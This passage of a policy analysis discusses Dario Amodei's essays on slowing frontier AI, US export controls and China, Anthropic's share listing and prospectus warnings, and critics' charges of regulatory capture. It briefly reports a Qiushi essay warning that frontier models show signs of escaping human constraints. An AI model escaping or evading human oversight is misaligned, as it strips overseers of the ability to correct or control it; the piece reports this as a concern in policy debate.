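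There is a tension in Amodei's third step, because he wants to coordinate with China while keeping the best chips out of its hands. He supports three bills in Congress to tighten export controls. The controls may give China a reason to negotiate, since it has more to gain from an agreement while it is behind, but they may also convince Chinese officials that Americans talk about safety to stay ahead. A Toda Peace Institute commentary on Amodei's June essay argues that if the risks are as great as he says, governance can't be limited to a coalition of democracies. It calls for a UN process on verifying frontier AI before the next big leap in capability, and for a body with broader membership that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

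In January, Amodei had assumed that authoritarian states would keep developing AI. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, gave some reason to doubt that. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Because the journal's main readers are Chinese officials, the essay is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech to foreigners would be. But the essay did not offer to slow development, and China's leaders could believe its warnings and still decide that catching up was the safest course.

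### Selling shares in a dangerous technology

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, between Amodei's two essays. In its prospectus, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks". Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over one they leave out, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. But lawyers check these documents closely, and it is hard to argue that Anthropic mentioned existential risks to make its shares more attractive.

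Karpf notes that Anthropic's pitch before the share sale also described a potential market of $30 trillion. He thinks the listing shows Amodei's priorities, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay it. Amodei could answer that careful work at the frontier is expensive. But the listing adds shareholders who want growth, and extending a six-week delay to a year will be harder when they can watch the share price fall. The shares had fallen below the offer price of $83 in the week before the second essay. On the morning Amodei announced the delay, they rose about 8 percent to $98.85, The Straits Times reports. One morning's trading can't show what investors think of a slowdown, but it suggests that a six-week delay didn't frighten them.

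OpenAI postponed its own listing but continued to raise money, which exposes it to the same expectations. Both companies also kept releasing models despite the talk of slowing development. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before it announced its pause in general releases, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the same month.

### Who agreed and who objected

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the September essay within hours. They gave up nothing by doing so. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the essay.

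Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and says that the "frontier" in Amodei's plan "functions like a moat". David Sacks made a similar complaint in 2025, that Anthropic was using fear to capture its regulators. A slowdown could well suit a company that is ahead, since it leaves rivals less chance to overtake. But the speed limit would make a poor moat, because it applies to models that advance the frontier. The leader would have to wait, while a company that is still catching up could use its new model immediately.

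Mowshowitz has the opposite complaint. He thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei merely asserts that careful engineering and moderate caution will make the risks from much stronger ones very small. He agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability. He considers even the best practices that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies Anthropic speeding up the race.
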